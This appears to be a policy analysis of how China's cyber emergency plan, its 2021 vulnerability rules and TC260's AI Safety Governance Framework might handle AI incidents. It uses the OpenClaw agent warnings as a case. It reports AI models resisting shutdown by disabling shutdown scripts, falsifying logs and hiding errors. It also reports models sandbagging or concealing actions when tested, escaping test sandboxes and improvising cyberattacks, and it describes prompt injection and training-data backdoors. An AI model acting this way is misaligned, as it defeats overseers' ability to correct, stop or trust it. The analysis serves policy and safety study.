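The agencies faced a real test in early 2026, when OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, became popular in China. A user installs it on a computer or rented server, connects it to a language model and lets it read files, send messages and run programs. Chinese users called running it "raising lobsters", after its lobster emblem. The dates below come mainly from Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China.

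MIIT issued the first warning through its vulnerability database on 5 February, citing "relatively high security risks" in certain versions. It advised users to check whether their installations were reachable from the public internet, close unnecessary access, and tighten permissions and password handling.

CNCERT followed in mid-March with a warning about four risks: prompt injection, in which text hidden in a web page hijacks an agent; the agent misunderstanding what the user wanted; malicious plug-ins; and known vulnerabilities. CNCERT advised users to keep the agent's control port off the public internet, run it in an isolated environment, avoid storing keys in plain text and install plug-ins only from trusted sources.

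A week later the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency, published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" and warned that people could use OpenClaw to spread misinformation. The manual received more than a million views on the social network RedNote, and WeChat users forwarded a *People's Daily* report on CNCERT's warning more than 100,000 times.

CNCERT then wrote more detailed guidance, with separate advice for ordinary users, companies, cloud providers and developers. TC260 released a draft practice guide on installing, configuring, using and removing OpenClaw and on choosing a cloud service for it. Because many people ran the agent on rented servers, the AI Industry Alliance, a state-backed industry body, collected good practice from cloud providers and tested their security. Researchers at CAICT, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Nanjing University disclosed a vulnerability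 and published a patch.

By late April, TC260 had also published a 90-page report on agents in general, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The report identifies 11 threats and proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two. Most of the threats are practical, such as data leaks and unauthorised tool use, but the report also recommends limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

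The agencies responded competently to insecure software, warning people before any widely reported disaster and giving advice specific enough to follow. But the response was slow for an emergency, with about five weeks between the first two warnings. It also seems to have taken place outside the 2017 plan, without a coloured warning or a response level. Of CNCERT's four risks, only misunderstanding users' wishes comes from the AI's own judgement. The remedy was to limit what the agent could access, which works as long as the user stays in control of the machine.

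### What would work for AI emergencies

CNCERT's constant monitoring would be valuable if an AI system spread like WannaCry. MIIT's 2017 measures on threats to the public internet would also help, because they cover threats that "may" harm the public as well as those that already have (可能或已经对公众造成危害). The authorities can use these measures to get malicious addresses blocked and flawed products repaired. If investigators knew which servers an escaped model was using, telecoms companies could cut those servers off.

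Finding the servers would be harder, because a copy of a model on a rented server might look like any other customer's software, and its traffic like ordinary cloud use. The developer or the cloud provider would probably detect the copy before CNCERT's sensors did, so the attention to cloud providers in the OpenClaw case was sensible.

The 2017 plan's drills would carry over easily to AI, since it already requires provinces and ministries to hold at least one a year. A ministry could rehearse a failed AI shutdown command next year without a new law. The plan also requires provinces to build expert response teams, according to The Star's *China rolls out national cyber threat response plan* (2017), a Reuters report. The plan's warning colours would work for AI too, if officials agreed on what a red warning meant.

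The 2017 plan does not supply that agreement, because its criteria measure outages and lost data. The top level has a catch-all, but it covers only cybersecurity incidents that "pose an especially serious threat" and "cause an especially serious impact" (构成特别严重威胁、造成特别严重影响), which is most naturally read as requiring both. A model that could design a pathogen but had not yet done so would not meet the second condition. CAICT's 2025 rating of two code-generation models as high-risk did not by itself meet the criteria for any of the plan's levels either.

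CNCERT is also poorly placed to judge how dangerous a model is. The public bug hunt it organised on Chinese AI products in 2025 was useful practice, but finding a way to trick a chatbot is different from measuring how much the chatbot would help a novice attack a power grid. CAICT moved closer to that work in February 2026, when it added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its AI Safety Benchmark, though the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new risks. CAICT answers to MIIT and CNCERT to the CAC, and neither the 2017 plan nor the benchmark appears to provide for a national warning after a bad test result. Officials from both institutes are vice-chairs of TC260's AI safety working group, set up in March 2026, where they could at least write a standard that provides for one.

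Investigations would also be harder if the AI system involved could tamper with the evidence. Researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile put ten leading models into situations where they could finish a task only by doing something malicious. According to AI Safety in China's account of the paper, eight of the ten misbehaved more than 65 percent of the time, and agents that expected a shutdown sometimes falsified logs and hid errors. The situations were designed to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are weak evidence of how often models misbehave in everyday use. But incident reports depend on logs, so for incidents involving an AI agent, CNCERT would need records that the agent could not edit.

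## The 2021 rules on reporting software vulnerabilities

The cybersecurity incident plan deals mostly with attacks and failures. A separate text, the Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities (网络产品安全漏洞管理规定), covers flaws that nobody has exploited yet. MIIT, the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security issued it on 12 July 2021, and it took effect on 1 September. They issued it through a notice and not by ministerial order, so it is a departmental normative document (部门规范性文件), which ranks below departmental rules such as the 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI. The legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* still lists it among China's cybersecurity rules (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026).

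The regulations cover flaws in hardware and software, not unlawful content. They also require companies to tell the government about a danger before it has hurt anyone, which the Interim Measures require only for unlawful content and use. A duty to report dangerous AI models could therefore borrow much from the regulations.

### Who must report

*Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021), a note from the law firm Han Kun, sorts the duties by type of organisation.

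| Who | Main duties | Must they tell MIIT? | Fine for an organisation (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers of network products | Verify and fix the flaw; tell upstream suppliers and affected users | Yes, within two days | 50,000 to 500,000 yuan |
| Network operators | Verify and repair the flaw at once | No | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to one million for critical infrastructure |
| People and platforms that find, collect or publish flaws | Prevent leaks; obey the limits on publishing | No | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |
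| Anyone else | Do not exploit flaws, or unlawfully collect, sell or publish them | No, but encouraged | 100,000 to one million yuan |

For the first three groups, the fines apply only if the organisation refuses to correct the problem or serious consequences follow. A company that reported late for the first time would normally get an order and a warning. The 2025 amendment of the Cybersecurity Law may have changed the amounts.

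Lawyers and analysts disagree about whether operators, a category that includes almost any company with a website, must report vulnerabilities. In *US-China Tech* (2022), the law firm Linklaters agrees with Duan and Xie that operators have no firm duty to report. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study for the American think tank Atlantic Council, says that companies must also report flaws in products they merely use. The lawyers' reading seems better, because the two-day deadline is in Article 7, which is addressed to providers.

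MIIT opened its vulnerability database on the day the regulations took effect. According to SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, a report must give the product's name, model and version, and describe the flaw's technical features, harm and scope of impact. MIIT then passes the report to CNCERT and to a notification centre under the Ministry of Public Security.

The two days start when a provider discovers the flaw or hears about it from someone else. Cary and Del Rosso cite data from the security company Mandiant showing that in 2018 and 2019 companies took about nine days to patch a reported flaw. At that pace, MIIT would learn of a typical flaw about a week before a fix existed.

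### Limits on publishing and on telling foreigners

Article 9 restricts people who find flaws. They may not:

- publish a flaw before the provider has a remedy, unless they assess it jointly with the provider and report to MIIT and the police ministry, which then handle publication;
- publish details of flaws in systems that operators are currently using;
- exaggerate a flaw's danger;
- publish tools made for exploiting flaws;
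- publish flaws during major national events without the police ministry's approval;
- give undisclosed details to overseas organisations or individuals, other than the product's provider.

Researchers outside China also usually wait for a fix before publishing a flaw, but they often set a deadline. Google's researchers normally publish after 90 days even if the vendor has done nothing. The Chinese regulations set no such deadline, so a slow vendor can keep a flaw from the public for a long time, though it risks a penalty for not fixing the flaw.

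*China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* (Schneier, 2021) points out that the last restriction still lets researchers warn a foreign manufacturer. A researcher in Shanghai who finds a flaw in Windows may tell Microsoft but not the American government's cybersecurity agency. If the regulations apply to AI, a Chinese laboratory that learned to strip the safeguards from an American model could tell the model's developer, but could not warn a foreign AI safety institute until the method was public. Secrecy and data export laws add further limits.

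### Log4j and Alibaba Cloud

The best-known test of the system came within three months. On 24 November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, a researcher at Alibaba Cloud, privately reported a severe flaw in Log4j to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains it. Log4j is a free program that other software uses to record its activity. By 9 December people were discussing the flaw on security forums, and Chen told Apache about the discussions. By some estimates one in ten digital systems was vulnerable.

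Later that month MIIT suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months. The company's statement indicated that it had failed to tell the ministry promptly. *Dragon tails* (Scott, Brackett and colleagues, 2022), another Atlantic Council study, argues that MIIT appeared to have punished Alibaba for following, or nearly following, accepted good practice.

The legal basis for the suspension is unclear. Scott and colleagues think the regulations could apply, but an anonymous source told them that MIIT had more likely relied on the partnership contract, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported the same. The contract is the more convincing explanation, for two reasons. Alibaba did not make Log4j, so the regulations required it to report the flaw only if its own products were also affected, and Duan and Xie do not list suspension from a partnership among the penalties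 for providers. The legal basis may not matter much to a Chinese company, since the lesson either way is to tell the ministry as well as the manufacturer.

### Disclosures after 2021

Critics expected Chinese researchers to stop reporting flaws to foreign companies. Scott and colleagues tested this with public records in which five companies credit the people who reported flaws to them. They used 14,740 records from Apple, 4,355 from Microsoft, 3,307 from Red Hat, 1,363 from VMware and 335 from F5. They looked for a drop in Chinese reports around three dates: the draft of a related data law in July 2020, the publication of the regulations and their entry into force. They found some effect, but smaller and less consistent than they had expected.

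The study's data were messy. Company names had many spellings, the same flaw could appear several times, and a flaw's publication date could be well after its discovery. The study had at most about a year of data from after the regulations took effect. American sanctions on Chinese companies also came at about the same time as the 2020 draft.

Publication inside China fell more clearly. CNCERT's public database listed a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems each year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022, according to Cary and Del Rosso. They suggest that CNCERT was waiting for patches before publishing. Since patched flaws should have appeared in the database eventually, they also suggest that MIIT may not have been passing reports on to manufacturers. One foreign company that reported its own flaws to MIIT told them that it received no reports from the ministry and was hearing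 about far fewer flaws from China than before. This is only one company's account, and the number of listings may have fallen because researchers stopped volunteering reports to CNCERT once MIIT had a compulsory system.

Newer figures are more encouraging. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) counts flaws in Chinese products listed in CVE, the international catalogue of publicly known flaws. Chinese vendors published about 39 a month in 2024 and 62 a month between April and September 2026. Over the same period, flaws credited to independent researchers rose from 84 a month to 142, while entries found only in CNCERT's database fell from 33 a month to eight. Because the data start in 2024, they cannot show what the 2021 regulations changed, but they do show that public disclosure has continued. Mosk also points out that public data cannot reveal flaws the authorities have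 withheld from every database.

*Red Vulns Rising*, Edwards's analysis for the security company Bitsight, found about 1,400 flaws that appeared in the Chinese databases before they were public anywhere else, often by several months.

### Possible access by the security services

The more serious accusation is that China's spies use the reports. The regulations do not name any intelligence agency as a recipient, but Cary and Del Rosso traced a route by which reports could reach one. MIIT must share reports with CNCERT, which distributes data from its own database to partner organisations that are supposed to use it to protect their customers. The partners include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, a military contractor linked to the hacking of the American insurer Anthem, and a centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that studies both attack and defence. In an interview with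 The Record, a cybersecurity news site, Cary compared this to making American companies report flaws to their civilian cybersecurity agency and then inviting the CIA and NSA to become partners in its database.

This is good evidence of access but weaker evidence of use. Cary and Del Rosso did not trace any flaw from a compulsory report to an attack, and they could not view MIIT's database, which is open only to Chinese nationals with a Chinese phone number. Their main evidence of use comes from Microsoft, which reported in 2022 that Chinese hacking groups were using more zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before a fix exists. Microsoft thought the regulations were the "likely" cause, but it had less than a year of data.

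Older evidence concerns a different database, which the Ministry of State Security runs itself. In 2017, Recorded Future's *China’s Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications* examined 300 flaws and concluded that the ministry had probably delayed listing some serious ones. In one case, a Chinese group was exploiting a flaw in Microsoft Office during a 57-day delay. A follow-up, Recorded Future's *China Altered Public Vulnerability Data to Conceal MSS Influence*, found that someone had since changed the publication dates. Recorded Future had picked the 300 flaws for their unusual delays or links to Chinese hackers, so they are weak evidence of how often the ministry delayed listings.

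The state security ministry also gets flaws from its own suppliers. By Cary and Del Rosso's count, 151 companies together had to give its database at least 1,955 flaws a year as a condition of membership. Leaked chats from the hacking contractor i-Soon, described by Insurance Journal (2025), suggest that a Chinese hacking contest also supplied flaws to the police ministry. These channels make it more plausible that reported flaws are used in attacks, but harder to blame the 2021 regulations for any particular attack.

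Some American accounts are less cautious. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) states as fact that the Ministry of State Security exploits flaws submitted to the government. CSIS's *China’s Weaponization of Global Cyber Supply Chains* argues that the regulations and several other laws together let the state insert flaws into Chinese products, though the regulations themselves do not grant that power.

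The official justification is defensive. *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Mok, 2021) imposes duties on providers that are meant to get flaws patched promptly, ensure they are published reasonably and help users protect themselves. Cary and Del Rosso accept that the system could help defenders. If security companies can see the reports, they can learn to detect an attack before a patch exists. A team attached to MIIT's database also helps app makers fix flaws.

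Katie Moussouris, who helped pioneer programmes that pay researchers for finding flaws, raised a different objection in The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*. She said that a government that gathers unpatched flaws in one place creates a valuable target for hackers. This objection doesn't depend on the government's motives, and it would apply more strongly to a database of ways to make AI models dangerous.

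### Whether a model is a network product

Linklaters takes its definition of a network product from the Cybersecurity Law and national standards. The definition covers hardware, software (including application software) and systems that process information "according to certain rules and procedures" as part of a network. Chatbot apps and installed AI agents such as OpenClaw easily fit this definition, and MIIT has already issued a warning about OpenClaw through its database.

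It is less clear whether the reporting duty covers a model that users can reach only through a website. The 2019 draft of the regulations covered flaws in "network product, service, and system," according to DigiChina's *Translation*, but the final title mentions only products. A company that hosts its own model could argue that it is an operator providing a service, which would have to repair a flaw but not report it.

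Open weights, the downloadable numbers that make up a trained model, are probably software under such a broad definition, even though they do nothing until other software runs them. No regulator appears to have settled the question. Article 7 covers flaws in products that a company provides to others, so it most likely doesn't cover a model that a developer uses only internally. The Interim Measures have the same gap for internal models.

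### Flaws that fit and flaws that do not

The 2021 rules best fit ordinary bugs in AI software. Trend Micro's *Introducing ÆSIR* describes 21 flaws that the company's AI-assisted system has found since mid-2025 in products from NVIDIA, Tencent and others. Each has a CVE number, and a developer can fix it with an update.

The regulations fit back doors in a model less well. Suppose someone tampers with a model's training data so that it writes insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. An attacker could exploit this flaw, and the developer could report and replace the affected version. But the developer may not know which other phrases trigger this behaviour, or whether retraining has removed it. If the developer planted the back door, the regulations depend on that same developer to report it.

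Prompt injection only partly fits these rules. A developer can stop an agent from sending files to strangers and report that as a fix, but no single patch removes the underlying weakness, which is that models do not reliably separate instructions from the material they read. Article 9 bans publication before a remedy exists, so a strict official could use it to block the publication of research on a weakness that users need to know about. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) argues that information-sharing systems generally assume a patch or a change of settings will solve the problem, and that attacks that poison or trick a model often cannot be fixed that way.

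The rules are poorly suited to deceptive behaviour by AI models. If a model hides its mistakes from the people testing it, there may be no attacker and no faulty code. A developer could file a report, but answering the form's questions about product version and technical features would not give officials the information they needed, such as how often the model deceives people and whether it behaves differently when it detects a test.

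A model that can design a pathogen may be working as its developer intended when it trained the model on biology, so a dangerous capability is not a flaw in the usual sense. The duty to tell users about a problem could do harm here, because malicious users would learn from the warning what the model can do. Developers would need to report the capability to MIIT confidentially and not notify users until safeguards were ready.

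No deadline can solve the problem of open-weight models that people have already downloaded. A developer can publish a safer version within a day, but it cannot recall those copies and may not know who has them. The regulations are based on the assumption that users want the update, but someone using a model to attack a power grid does not want it.

AI could also overwhelm the system with ordinary flaws. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic gave a group of large American organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding flaws. Mosk found that the number of flaws Google disclosed rose from about 70 a month before the launch to 671 a month between June and September, while Microsoft's rose from about 100 to 592. If Chinese companies made discoveries at that rate, each would have to send MIIT hundreds of reports a month, most of them on unpatched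 flaws. Scott and colleagues already doubted in 2022 that the ministry could handle the volume. However, a sudden rise in reports from a single AI developer would give officials a hint that its models had become dangerous in the wrong hands.

### AI databases and standards

In 2023 MIIT's system had five specialised databases, covering general network products, industrial control systems, Chinese-made technology for government use, connected vehicles and mobile apps, but none for AI. MIIT could add one without changing the regulations, which would give AI companies an obvious place to send reports. But a new database would not settle which AI problems count as vulnerabilities or how to rank them.

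A standard could set out how to classify AI vulnerabilities, but TC260's priorities for 2026, as listed by AI Safety in China, don't include one. They do include agent safety, AI guardrails and a scheme for grading the security of AI applications. The grading scheme comes closest, though its title suggests that it will rank applications rather than individual flaws.

TC260's new AI safety working group would probably draft any such standard. One of the group's vice-chairs comes from the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which outside researchers link to the Ministry of State Security. Foreign developers who distrust the 2021 regulations would probably distrust an AI version for the same reason.

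## The AI Safety Governance Framework, from version 1.0 to 3.0

The national emergency plan, the cybersecurity plan and the vulnerability regulations cover an AI problem only if it fits a category that officials created for something else. TC260 wrote its AI Safety Governance Framework (人工智能安全治理框架) specifically for AI. The Framework lists the risks of AI, matches them with technical and policy measures, and gives guidelines to people who develop, run and use AI systems. TC260 released version 1.0 on 9 September 2024, version 2.0 on 15 September 2025 and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, each during China's annual cybersecurity week. All three versions are guidance that companies are not legally required to follow.

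Version 1.0 called for AI incident tracking, shared threat information, emergency plans and drills. That was five months before the national emergency plan mentioned AI and seven months before the Politburo study session. The later versions say much more about loss of control.

| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | TC260, with input from across the AI field | TC260 and CNCERT, with institutes, universities and companies | TC260, with two CAC bodies, other institutes and companies |
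| Classes of risk | Inherent, application | Inherent, application, derivative | The same three, with separate headings for agents and embodied AI |
| Loss of control | A future ethical risk | A governing principle, and an appendix that puts human control first | A governing principle, and a present problem with some models |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | One clause on weapons, one on cyberattacks | A longer passage on weapons knowledge | A separate heading and box on cyberattacks |
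| Open models | Flaws spread when developers reuse a model | Criminals can train malicious models | Users can remove safeguards, and developers cannot fix every copy |
| Monitoring, sharing and emergencies | One measure covering tracking, sharing, plans and drills | Circuit breakers, and international sharing of threat information | A principle covering laws, monitoring, warning and response |

### The drafters

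The CAC has guided the framework's development, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. To produce a version 1.0 that companies would accept, TC260 collected views from across the AI field. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls this version a "toolbox" that laid the groundwork for more detailed rules.

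TC260 and CNCERT released version 2.0 together. Its acknowledgements list influential technical institutes close to the government, research laboratories, universities, and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei.

The official announcement of version 3.0, carried in Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), names two other bodies, the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology support centre. It does not name CNCERT, but it mentions other institutes and companies, so CNCERT may still have taken part.

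### The emergency clause in version 1.0

Most of the first version's emergency policy is in clause 5.7 of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024). The clause calls for three things:

- continuous tracking and analysis of vulnerabilities, defects, risks, threats and safety incidents in AI technologies, products and services;
- a mechanism, set up with developers and service providers, for reporting and sharing information on risks and threats;
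- an emergency response mechanism for AI incidents, with emergency plans and drills.

TC260's clause goes clearly beyond the reporting duties in the Interim Measures because it covers vulnerabilities as well as incidents and is not limited to unlawful content.

But every sentence in the English version of the clause starts with "we should", and "we" is never defined. The clause does not name an agency to receive reports, set a deadline, define severity levels or specify who may see the shared information. The 2021 vulnerability regulations specify both an agency and a deadline.

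Clause 6.2(h) is a little more specific, asking service providers to report incidents and vulnerabilities promptly to the "competent authorities", again without naming them. The ten guidelines for developers contain no similar request. They ask developers to test their models regularly and write detailed reports on any safety problems, but not to send those reports to anyone. If a laboratory found that an unreleased model could plan a cyberattack on a power grid, it could follow the guidelines for developers in full without telling the government.

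A few other clauses would help with ordinary failures. Developers should be able to return a commercial product to an earlier version. AI systems used in government, critical infrastructure and public safety should have "high-efficient emergency management and control measures", and their users should be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident. All of these would help a hospital whose diagnostic model suddenly started making mistakes, but they would do little about a model that had copied itself to servers its developer did not control.

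Clause 5.1 is closer to frontier risk. It calls for registering AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold", as well as systems used in particular industries. Filing under the Interim Measures depends instead on a service's potential influence on the public. The clause specifies neither a figure for the threshold nor an agency to keep the register.

TC260 developed the emergency part of clause 5.7 first. It released a draft emergency guide for generative AI services three months after version 1.0 and the final guide on 22 September 2025, as *AI Safety in China #23* reported.

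### Risk classes and grading

Version 1.0 lists 26 risks in two classes. Inherent risks, such as biased training data or a back door in a model, come from the technology itself. Application risks come from how people use it, and include fraud, cyberattacks and false information.

Version 2.0 added a third class, derivative risks, for AI's wider effects on society and the environment. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, these include job losses, pressure on energy and other resources, and threats to education and innovation. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps the three classes and names escape from human control (脱离人类控制) as a possible derivative risk.

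The order of the application risks has changed too. Version 1.0 began with "information and content safety", which covered false information, discrimination and threats to "ideological security". Version 3.0 begins with AI agents, which are software that can take actions, followed by embodied AI, such as robots and self-driving vehicles, and then cyberattacks. Order is weak evidence of priority, and version 3.0 still warns of attackers who trick a model into producing illegal information.

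The Framework also counts American export controls as a safety risk, though it does not name the United States. Versions 1.0 and 3.0 both criticize "certain countries" for using unilateral measures to disrupt the AI supply chain. Version 1.0 warns that China could lose access to chips, software and tools, and version 3.0 adds services to the list. English readers would not normally expect trade policy in a document on AI safety, but the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security."

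Version 1.0 had proposed classifying and grading AI systems without explaining how. Version 2.0 grades their risks by three factors:

- the application scenario, meaning what people use the system for;
- the level of intelligence, meaning how capable the system is;
- the scale of application, meaning how widely people use it.

The result is one of five levels, which SESEC translates as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. These levels describe a system's risk in advance, while the four levels in the cybersecurity incident plan describe events. An "extremely serious" AI risk therefore does not lead to a red warning or any other step under that plan.

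Sheehan and Singer find the grading system rather abstract and "a bit bureaucratic", though they note that TC260 wants regulators in each sector to adapt it. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading. Version 3.0 keeps the three factors, calls for measures that match the level of risk, and has an appendix on grading principles.

The three grading factors, purpose, level of intelligence and scale, seem to suit a medical chatbot better than a frontier model. A chatbot used by millions of patients has a sensitive purpose and a large scale, so it would get a high grade. A much more capable model that only fifty researchers use inside a company would have a small scale and perhaps a harmless stated purpose. It would get a high grade only if its level of intelligence outweighed the other two factors. No sector regulator is clearly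 responsible for models that companies use only internally.

### Loss of control

In version 1.0, loss of control was the last of three ethical risks, after discrimination and disruption of the social order. Under the heading "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future", TC260 described AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and attempts to "seize control from humans". *AI Safety in China #17* credited version 1.0 with a substantial treatment of frontier risks. This is a fair description of the list of risks, but less so of the measures. The section on countering ethical risks has two measures. One is to filter training data and check outputs for discrimination, and the other is the clause on emergency management in key sectors.

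Version 2.0 gave the subject more weight. The China Daily article *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) describes a move from a static list of risks to governance over a system's whole life cycle. TC260 added a principle on trustworthy application and preventing loss of control, and an appendix of basic principles for trustworthy AI. The first item in the appendix calls for a system of human control at critical stages, so that people keep the final say.

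Version 2.0 also suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for "extreme situations", which is more specific than any measure in version 1.0. Officials seem to have noticed it, since Chongqing's AI plan of July 2026 uses both terms.

Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who wrote an official explanation of version 2.0, considered its discussion of extreme risks one of the most important changes and thought it brought existential risks from AI into policy. Version 2.0 also introduced the idea of shared guidelines for catastrophic AI risks. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) treats this as an explicit call for such guidelines. Version 3.0 repeats the idea, but the Chinese verb is "study" (积极研究应对人工智能灾难性风险的共识性准则), which suggests that TC260 had no guidelines to announce a year after version 2.0.

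Version 3.0 treats loss of control as partly a present problem. The preface warns that AI is already showing signs of "recursive self-improvement" (自我递归提升), in which AI systems improve themselves and so speed up further progress. It says that people should watch closely whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. It is notable that an official Chinese text acknowledges that these signs have "already" (已) appeared, although a preface assigns no tasks.

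The list of inherent risks then includes models that behave in unexpected ways. To complete a task, a model may break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its testers, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. An accompanying box, titled "risk of unexpected autonomous behaviour" (非预期自主行为风险), gives three kinds of example from industry reports:

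- some models that received a shutdown instruction kept working by changing or disabling the shutdown script;
- some models that recognised a test did deliberately worse, or covered up what they had done, to get a more favourable result;
- some models broke out of an isolated test environment and into real outside systems to raise their scores.

TC260 concludes that such behaviour threatens both people's ability to control and interrupt AI and the reliability of safety tests. This passage is more useful than its 2024 equivalent because it describes things testers can observe and leaves out self-awareness. It also shows a weakness in version 2.0's one-click control, which would not work if a model disabled its shutdown script. A reliable switch would have to be out of the model's reach, such as on the data centre's power supply or network connection.

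The box names no models, developers or dates. Readers cannot tell whether any of the cases occurred in China or how often the behaviour appeared. Two years earlier, clause 5.7 had called for tracking incidents. A national record would have let TC260 answer both questions, at least for Chinese companies.

### Weapons and cyberattacks

Version 1.0 of the Framework already warns that AI could greatly reduce the expertise needed to design, make, obtain and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The same clause covers cyber weapons that find and exploit vulnerabilities automatically.

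Version 2.0 explains the danger in more detail. A passage on "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to these weapons warns that terrorists could obtain such knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while it prepares an answer. Sheehan and Singer think the passage may be the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern AI models, during training, inevitably absorb knowledge with both civilian and military uses.

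One of the quoted measures, keeping sensitive data on weapons out of a model's training data, was already in version 1.0 in almost the same words. It may reduce what a model knows, but it does not stop the model from looking up a dangerous document later. Version 1.0 also asked companies to trace the end use of their systems to prevent weapons-making. A company could do this for a chatbot it hosts, by monitoring conversations, but not for a model that people have downloaded.

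Version 3.0 covers cyberattacks in considerably more detail than version 1.0, which described AI mainly as a tool that makes human attackers faster. Version 3.0 lists three dangers. First, attackers can carry out complex operations by giving instructions in ordinary language. Second, defences based on fixed rules and known samples may fail against attacks that adapt. Third, an agent with a legitimate task may decide by itself to attack another system to finish the task, which in serious cases could cause widespread cyber incidents "without warning" (无预警).

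A second box on this last danger says that companies now let agents use networks, run programs and handle files, so faulty reasoning can lead directly to real actions if safeguards are weak. In research and tests, advanced models have repeatedly completed multi-step simulated attacks, bypassed the limits of a test environment and connected to outside networks.

An attack that no human intended is hard to plan for. The 2017 cybersecurity plan depends on early signs that officials can turn into colour-coded warnings. An AI agent that improvises an attack during an office task might give no such signs, and the company running it might be slower than others to suspect its own software.

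### Open models

Version 1.0 mostly treated openness as an advantage. It encouraged developers to release AI technology under open-source terms to make China's supply chain more secure. It came nearest to a warning in a clause on reuse, where it noted that flaws in a foundation model pass to the products other companies build on it.

By 2025 Chinese developers had released many powerful open models, and version 2.0 became the first authoritative Chinese document to discuss their risks, according to Sheehan and Singer. It warned that open models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models", but the only measure it proposed was to assess more thoroughly how flaws spread from foundation models and open-source models. Sheehan and Singer call this unsatisfying, and it does not address criminals who train malicious models on purpose.

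Version 3.0 describes the problem more precisely, stating that users can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms and that nobody can update or repair every copy (无法实现全局更新修复). The inability to fix every copy already weakens the 2021 vulnerability regulations and would limit an emergency plan in the same way.

The same paragraph criticises closed models because their makers design the safeguards alone, outsiders can hardly check them, and users cannot adjust them. These complaints are reasonable, but they also suit China, whose companies lead in open models while their American rivals mostly keep theirs closed. In an interview published as China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, says that version 3.0 also calls for stronger management of open-source safety.

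### Monitoring and emergency response in version 3.0

Principle 1.5 of version 3.0, "trustworthy application, preventing loss of control" (可信应用、防范失控), calls for a system of "laws and regulations, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response" (法律法规、技术监测、风险预警、应急响应体系) so that AI always stays under human control. The last three items repeat Xi's formula of April 2025, and TC260 put laws and regulations before them.

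In this principle, "loss of control" refers to agents whose behaviour is out of control (智能体行为失控), so the term clearly describes machines, unlike in the CAC's draft rule on companion chatbots.

Principle 1.4 deals with international cooperation. Version 1.0 supported an international AI institution within the United Nations framework. Version 3.0 instead names WAICO, the organisation China proposed in 2025, as a platform for this cooperation.

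The state media article *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (CCTV News, 2026) says companies should improve their internal management and emergency procedures so they can discover, locate and deal with problems. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. Li also wanted emergency tests throughout an AI system's life, in addition to assessments at fixed stages.

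Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance suggested that industry bodies pass incident notices and other useful knowledge to security companies and the organisations that use AI. This would help companies learn from each other's failures, which requiring them to report to the authorities does not do by itself. It would work only if companies trusted the industry bodies not to embarrass them.

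Version 3.0 also has a nine-page appendix on managing the risks of AI agents, the longest of its three appendices. The main text divides those risks into four groups: excessive permissions or stolen identities; tasks that the agent misunderstands or an attacker redirects; compromised tools and plug-ins; and memory that is wrong, polluted or stolen. Most of these problems had already appeared in official warnings about OpenClaw earlier in the year. They are mainly security problems in the narrow sense, which companies can reduce with tighter permissions and better software, while the box on unexpected behaviour concerns the model's own judgement.

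In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the Chinese version of the same interview, Wen explained the new attention to agents. Wen said that activity moved from the physical world into the virtual one in the internet era, but agents now act in the virtual world and affect the physical one. For emergency response, this means an AI incident may begin as a software fault and end as a traffic accident, with different agencies in charge of each.

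### How much the Framework counts for

Sheehan and Singer read version 2.0 as evidence of what China's AI policy experts think and as a possible preview of future standards and regulations. The wide range of contributors supports this reading, as do the events that followed version 1.0. TC260 published a draft plan for AI standards four months later, and the authorities completed standards on labelling AI-generated content within about a year. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn this kind of guidance into binding rules much faster than the United States would.

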